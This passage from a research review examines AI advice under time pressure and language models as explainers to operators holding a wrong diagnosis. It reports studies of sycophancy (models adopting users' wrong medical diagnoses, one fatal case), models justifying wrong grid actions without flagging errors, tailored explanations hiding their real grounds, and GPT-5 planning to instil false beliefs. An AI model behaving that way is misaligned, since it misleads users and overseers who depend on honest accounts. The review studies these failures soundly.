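Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the evidence for every price range agreed with it 53 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, the evidence group disagreed with it 24 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the recommendation group. Both groups took about 18 minutes in total. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing hypotheses takes more mental effort than following a recommendation, and nobody in the house-price experiment had to do it under time pressure.

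A serious objection is that an operator who never thinks of the right hypothesis won't ask for evidence about it. The three crews at Halden who assumed only one generator was leaking at a time might have asked about generator 2 or generator 3, but not about both together. Miller answers that the system can suggest likely options people have overlooked. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software highlights three of seven possible diseases.

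This answer works only if the system's designers have thought of the right hypothesis. The designers at Three Mile Island had not, and a tailored explanation would have faced the same problem. Even if "leak" is on the list, a crew convinced that the system is overfull might not look at it while a hundred alarms are sounding. A system that had inferred their diagnosis could interrupt them. On the other hand, evidence against their diagnosis might be enough to start them looking for another. The house-price experiment can't settle this, because it showed participants every hypothesis, so nobody had to think of one.

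The study also showed that evidence can mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. For one house, the system's evidence favoured a medium price, although the correct answer was high. In a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw the evidence for all three price ranges chose medium.

Continuous support has a similar weakness, since the table had no column for traffic. But pilots choosing an airport can at least see their options on a map, which engineers looking for a hidden fault often can't do.

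### Sick aliens against the clock

People may be more tempted to follow recommendations when time is short. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored one point and the second-best half a point. An AI recommended medicines, and would have scored 70 per cent on its own. Each recommendation came with a brief explanation, the same for everyone, that named an intermediate symptom pointing to the medicine.

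One group of participants saw the advice before deciding. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third saw no advice, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three arrangements.

In the second and clearer of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. One timer allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when time ran out, but participants could continue without penalty. The table leaves out the mixed group. Overreliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

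| Advice | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before deciding | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before deciding | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After deciding | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After deciding | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, showing the advice first or afterwards made no significant difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it afterwards, and they overrelied on it more (p = 0.04). The two groups were about equally accurate.

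Measuring only accuracy would miss the main risk. When the timer appeared, overreliance on early advice rose from 41 to 59 per cent, but accuracy fell by only 3 points, because people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. The AI might usually be wrong in an emergency unlike any the system was designed for.

Without a timer, people overrelied more on early advice when they received it only some of the time. This might be a concern for an emergency advisor, which also gives advice rarely, but the effect disappeared with a timer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that giving advice less often did not raise it further.

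### Habits that outlast the pressure

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on early advice did not rise significantly in the timed blocks (p = 0.13), seemingly because people who had worked under a timer kept working in much the same way without one.

Those who saw the advice first took 48 seconds per alien in the untimed blocks, compared with 76 seconds in the second experiment, where the untimed group never saw a timer. Practice could also make people faster in later blocks, but both experiments lasted 20 minutes, so the amount of practice was similar. The short blocks might have created some pressure, but early time pressure more likely explains most of the difference.

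If the same happens to operators, crews who train mainly in fast-moving simulations might decide too quickly even when they have time to think. The effect also means researchers should test different people in the timed and untimed conditions.

People differed consistently in how much they overrelied. In both experiments, participants in the more overreliant half of the group early on tended to be in that half later. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly, and none of those results reached significance. In the first experiment, behaviour in the first block predicted behaviour in the remaining three if that block had a timer (p = 0.006), but not if it didn't (p = 0.64). That comparison involved only about 100 people, but it suggests that predicting who will overrely in an emergency requires observing them under time pressure.

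This kind of record is a user model, though a much simpler one than an estimate of someone's diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues explored how a system could use it. On hard timed puzzles, the more overreliant people got 55 per cent right when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The less overreliant people did about as well either way, and were faster with the advice first. An assistant might therefore require some operators to give their own answer before it shows them advice. However, measuring overreliance requires cases where the advice is known to be wrong. Instructors can plant these in a simulator, but nobody would do so in a working control room.

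### When the pressure comes

An operator who has already made a wrong diagnosis is more like people who answer before seeing advice than people who see the advice first. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to give their own answer and the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. Participants estimated quantities and solved spatial puzzles. Giving them less time for their own answer affected the two tasks differently. Participants tended to keep their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to consider its suggestion.

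Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and more time made them better able to move away from it. Both results, though they seem to conflict, fit the idea that people in a hurry stay close to whatever answer they had first. Time pressure encourages overreliance when the AI gives its answer first, and it may make it harder for a correct explanation to change a diagnosis the operator has already made.

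The crew at Three Mile Island settled on a diagnosis within minutes, so a system that contradicted them would probably have had to overcome under-reliance on its advice. Experiments in which advice comes first therefore show a different danger from the one that matters for such a crew.

Experts are also susceptible to early advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did half of each set under time pressure. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An earlier analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), put the experts' reliance on the AI at 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale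 from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully).

One common way of measuring reliance on such a scale is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how far the expert moved towards the advice, but not whether the move improved the estimate. If the true figure is 40 per cent, moving to 50 made the estimate worse.

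### Testing explanations under time pressure

A countdown doesn't show how much pressure people are under. One also needs to know how long the task takes without it:

time pressure = time required / time available

A value above one means that people can't work at their normal pace. In the alien experiment, people who saw the advice first took 76 seconds without a timer and had 60 seconds with one, so the pressure was about 1.3. People who answered first got another 20 seconds to reconsider. If their untimed average of 79 seconds covers both steps, their pressure was about 1.0. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore be due to unequal pressure rather than to the order of the advice.

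An explanation adds to the time an operator needs to decide. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people took 1.9 times as long over their final decision when the important information was highlighted as when they had no explanation. They took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. Suppose an operator needs five seconds to consider a recommendation without an explanation and has 15 seconds in all. At these ratios, the decision would take about 10 seconds with highlighting, which is within the limit, but 20 with a written explanation. The people in the study could take as long as they liked, so a trained operator might need less time. Researchers should measure reading time with the people who will use the system.

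A deadline is also different from stress. Someone solving puzzles at home with a red timer has little to fear, while an engineer facing a possible meltdown may be badly stressed even with an hour to spare. An experiment could vary the two separately, for instance by giving crews a short limit in a quiet simulator and a long one amid alarms and casualties. Otherwise, researchers may not be able to tell whether an explanation failed because it was too long to read in time or too hard to follow under stress, and these problems need different fixes.

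Researchers should report accuracy and time together. Among people with a timer, those who saw the advice first earned roughly 1.1 points a minute, and those who saw it afterwards earned 0.8. Showing the advice first looks better for a doctor with a queue of patients. But for an operator with a minute to make a single decision, saving 14 seconds may have no value, while the lower overreliance that comes from showing the advice afterwards may matter a great deal. Vista's designers handled this trade-off by penalizing reading time.

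Average times can also hide how many people reach the right diagnosis before the damage begins, which matters most. Suppose a generic message leads 40 per cent of operators to the right diagnosis within 30 seconds and 80 per cent within two minutes, while a tailored one leads 60 per cent to it within 30 seconds but only 70 per cent within two minutes. The tailored message would be better for an engine fire and the generic one for a slow leak. A test of either message should include some operators who start with the right diagnosis and some who start with the wrong one, as well as cases in which the system is mistaken.

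### Emergency medical crews

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were more likely to be right when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their accuracy. Neither kind of support slowed their decisions.

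The recommendations came at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view, so this result does not necessarily contradict the pilots' poor results with recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations prompted people to check their own thinking, as some of the pilots had proposed. The result also does not show that recommendations are better than information, because the two kinds of support did not differ significantly. In a real trauma room the information keeps changing, which makes it much harder to know when to show a recommendation. Some clinicians used the recommendations to check their decisions, while others thought they lacked nuance and might bias clinicians' judgement.

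The written cases had a time limit, but participants had no real patient to treat. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who treat real patients under time pressure. They worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context, reduce their autonomy or get in the way of their work. These are opinions about future systems rather than tests of them, but they suggest that a crew might ignore a message that arrives at an awkward moment, however well it fits their beliefs.

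Hou and colleagues also explain why stress doesn't always harm performance. People who feel able to handle a situation may concentrate better, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to remember less and lose track of the task as a whole. The researchers cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but communicated less well and recalled less about the case afterwards.

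This is a reason for a system that explains itself to tie its messages to actions that crews have practised, and to repeat earlier readings instead of relying on crews to remember them. It also makes the crew's beliefs harder to infer just when the system most needs to infer them, because what crew members say to one another becomes less informative.

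## Language models as explainers to a mistaken user

Most of the systems described so far choose among readings or messages that their designers prepared in advance. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new explanation for each operator and reply to objections. To help an operator with a wrong diagnosis, it has to recognise the false belief, predict what the operator will do because of it, correct it, and hold to the correction if the operator objects. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, using short stories, quiz questions and simulated patients. The simulated patients state their wrong diagnoses openly, so the model doesn't have to infer them. None of the tests involved trained operators or time pressure.

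### Recognising a false belief

The best models of 2025 could already pass the classic tests. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a version of the Sally and Anne test for adults, who tend to overestimate the chance that a character will look where the object really is. GPT-5, released in 2025, put the chance that the character would look where the character had left the object at almost 100 per cent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, put it at 43 per cent in one version of the story and about 77 per cent in others.

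Smaller models are less dependable. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only 34 per cent were sensitive to what a character knew. A control room that kept its computers off the internet might have to use an open-weight model.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined how one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, solves the task. One group of its components detects a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same process also contributes when the outdated representation is a photograph, so it is not specific to minds. An explainer could use this process too, as long as it finds the right mismatch.

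In these stories a narrator describes what a character has seen, whereas an operator would tell the model what they think. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this case. The model reads "I believe that X" and has to say whether the user believes X. The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results for 24 models. Those released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, because they corrected the user instead of answering. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent.

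The wording of a belief also affects a model's accuracy. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models on 18 ways of stating a belief. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe", and 49 points lower after "I am certain". The five largest models performed well with users who said they were up to 80 per cent confident, but at 100 per cent their accuracy on false claims dropped by between 18 and 48 points. Such a model is therefore most likely to misreport an operator's belief when the operator is completely sure of a wrong diagnosis.

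Telling the models not to check facts largely fixed the problem, raising their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent for verbs such as "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent. The models can evidently report what someone believes, but they tend to answer whether the belief is true instead. An explainer needs both answers, which its designers could get by asking the two questions separately.

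### Predicting what the person will do

In a story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. A language model has to answer three questions: does Mary know about the mould, will she pay or report it, and was paying reasonable? A later version of the study covers 21 models, up to GPT-5. The strongest correctly identified what characters knew more than 95 per cent of the time, but most of them, including GPT-5, scored at least 30 percentage points lower on predicting what characters would do. The exception was o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, which predicted behaviour correctly 84.1 per cent of the time.

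*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three smaller open models on the same stories. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, correctly identified what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model usually predicted that people would act on information they didn't have. In a control room, it might correctly report that the engineer blames the sensor but still predict that the engineer will deal with the failed pump, and so give no warning.

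Reminding Llama of what the character knew raised its accuracy in predicting the character's behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Designers could similarly repeat the operator's inferred diagnosis each time they ask the model to predict an action. Showing Llama worked examples raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

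### Using the belief without being asked

A programmer sees an error message about a missing software package and asks an AI assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in an environment that doesn't include it. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but would not fix the error. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 390 cases in which a request rests on a mistaken belief like this one. Language models either proposed a solution directly or first had to infer the user's belief and background. Another language model scored the solutions, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts.

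The table gives the average solution score over the four subject areas, from tests in autumn 2026.

| Model | Solution requested directly | Belief inferred first | Belief inferred first, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |

The study did not test the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by then. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 when asked to think step by step, so its improvement came from considering the user and not just from reasoning for longer. Providing the earlier conversation helped much more, but that conversation also contained evidence about the problem itself. Average scores fell when the researchers supplied a belief and background taken from a different case, so wrong information about the user can be worse than none.

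Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and AI agents, and judged 47 per cent of the instructions incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1 per cent of those cases.

### Going along with a wrong diagnosis

In 2025 an elderly American with leukaemia refused treatment because an AI had convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited contradicted the AI, but by the time he accepted treatment it was too late to save him. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case as an example of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users too readily.

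Researchers tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a patient's symptoms and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms, so the model had no medical reason to change its answer. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when that diagnosis was close to the right one.

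Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular chatbots in autumn 2026, were among the models most resistant to a patient's wrong suggestion. They adopted the patient's close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7 and 15.7 per cent of conversations, respectively. However, they abandoned their own leading diagnosis in 29.5 and 41.5 per cent, often for one the patient hadn't suggested. On exam-style cases, each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply when it is on.

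The nine models changed their leading diagnosis in 65 per cent of conversations on average, even when patients expressed only mild doubt and named no alternative. Google's Gemma 3 changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2 per cent of conversations about a close alternative, while a version with extra medical training did so in only 48.3 per cent. Training on plant data might similarly make a control-room model less likely to change its diagnosis, but nobody in these studies tested this.

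Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open models to find out what makes them give in to false medical claims. The models did so in 2.5 per cent of trials when the claim came with the question, and in 7.0 per cent when the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given. These rates are lower than in the simulated consultations, where patients repeated their claim three times. After a challenge, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high with a user who claimed to be a physician as with a layperson. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate after a challenge only from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent.

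One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in to mistaken users less than 1 per cent of the time. It also judged all the trials, including its own, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. Users who cited several invented sources persuaded the models less often than users who cited none (5.7 against 8.7 per cent). The models' written reasoning suggests that this was because they examined the evidence when users offered some, and were more likely to give in when they doubted their own answer instead. An explainer might therefore give in less often if it asked operators for their reasons.

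The crew at Three Mile Island would have challenged such a system as experts and after it had given its diagnosis, which are the conditions in which the models gave in most. But a trained operator's objection, unlike the simulated patient's, can be evidence that the system is wrong, so an explainer that never changed its diagnosis would also be unsafe.

### Fluent accounts of a power grid

A language model may also have to explain what another system has done. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using records of German electricity demand. Their control software estimated demand every hour and raised, lowered or held generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus (both from 2024) or Gemini then wrote one sentence explaining the action.

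The researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten steps. The software's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, and none of the 30 explanations mentioned that the readings might be wrong. GPT-4o described one resulting increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", which matched the software's estimate but was wrong about the grid. The researchers could detect the error because they knew the true demand and the software stored its estimate as explicit numbers.

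Raval and colleagues tried only one size of drift, less than 1 per cent of the grid's capacity. They don't know whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The language models also received little information about earlier readings, which made a lasting shift hard to see.

The researchers then selected 20 steps at which the software had moved generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner rated an opposite action better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 80 per cent of these actions and Gemini justified 95 per cent, for instance by describing them as caution about costs. The justifications cited correct figures but didn't suggest that the actions might be wrong.

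Part of this result comes from the instructions, which were to explain why the software had chosen the action and to focus on practical implications, not the mathematics. Asking why implies that the software had a good reason. Raval and colleagues suggest asking whether the action was justified, but they haven't tested this. They also kept no clear record of how they picked the 20 cases. No human operators read the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have believed them.

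### How tailoring can hide the real grounds

Research on robots with theory of mind has a similar gap. The eight studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed did not check explanations against the robots' actual reasoning or report how many interactions succeeded and how many failed.

Checking an explanation against the system's reasoning matters more when the explanation is tailored, because the system chooses it for its effect on one person. In an invented example, a system initially assigns equal probability to a failed pump and a faulty flow sensor. The pump motor's current then adds a weight of evidence of 3 for pump failure and the pipe's temperature adds 0.5, which together raise the probability of pump failure to 97 per cent. The engineer distrusts the electrical instruments, so the system mentions only the temperature.

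The message is true and may well persuade the engineer, but it leaves out the current reading, on which the diagnosis depends. The system would still put the probability of pump failure at 95 per cent without the temperature, but at only 62 per cent without the current. If the current meter is faulty, the engineer, who already suspected the electrical instruments, has no chance to point this out.

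A language model's explanation can differ more from the real grounds for a diagnosis, because the model can write a convincing reason that played no part in the diagnosis. Model reconciliation avoids this by taking every correction from the system's own model. A language model that is good at changing beliefs can also instil false ones. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 planned actions, rather than conversations, to lead others to particular beliefs, some true and some false. It completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants did. If designers trained an explainer only to change operators' minds, they would reward this skill whether or not the diagnosis was right.

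Designers could instead choose the grounds before the model writes anything and check them as in the example, by removing the reading that the message would cite, running the diagnosis again and seeing how much the result changes. Because there are so many tailored explanations, the system might have to run this check itself during the emergency.

### Simulated crews at Three Mile Island

Simulated crews are attractive because licensed crews have too little time to try every combination of fault, belief and message. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to play three members of the crew at Three Mile Island. Each character had instructions about their knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. The simulation ran for 15 rounds, each representing about ten minutes. In each round, the program announced what was happening at the plant and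 the characters spoke in turn. The same language model then scored the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to identify the right action.

Of 30 runs, 23 produced usable scores, and 10 of those met all the criteria for resembling the real accident. In those 10, the crew took an average of 135 minutes to identify the right action, close to the 138 minutes Xiao and colleagues give for the real crew.

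This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hidden moderator kept the characters close to history. After each round, it privately told any character whose behaviour didn't fit the historical record to act differently. It intervened most often to stop characters from giving up the wrong diagnosis too early, mainly in rounds 9 to 12. In every usable run, the crew then found the right action between 130 and 140 minutes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the characters would have changed their minds sooner without the moderator, but they did no runs without it. DeepSeek's training data probably also included accounts of the accident, so the model may have been able to identify the right diagnosis from the start.

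The simulated crew also differs from the real one. The simulation casts George Kunder, a superintendent who arrived only later, as the lowest-ranking operator, and leaves out both control-room operators, Faust and Frederick. This is a serious flaw because the simulation is supposed to show how rank affects what people say. The score for suppressed objections was also 100 per cent in every usable run, so it can't distinguish a crew that discusses its doubts from one that doesn't.

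Simulated operators are more useful for testing the explainer than for studying people. Researchers can write a wrong diagnosis into a simulated operator's instructions and check whether the explainer infers it, much as the ASIST experimenters planted a false belief with their swapped legends. They can also run hundreds of combinations of faults and diagnoses to find confusing or unsafe messages before showing any to a licensed crew.

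Researchers write a simulated operator's beliefs into a prompt, whereas a real operator forms them through years of training and experience with leaking valves. Simulated operators can't show how many real crews would reach a wrong diagnosis, how long they would keep it or what would change their minds. Without a moderator, simulated operators might accept corrections too easily and make the explainer look more effective than it is, but a moderator might cancel the effect of a good message. To learn which reactions are realistic, researchers would have to compare them with recordings of real crews, such as those from Halden, in scenarios that weren't in the language model's training data.
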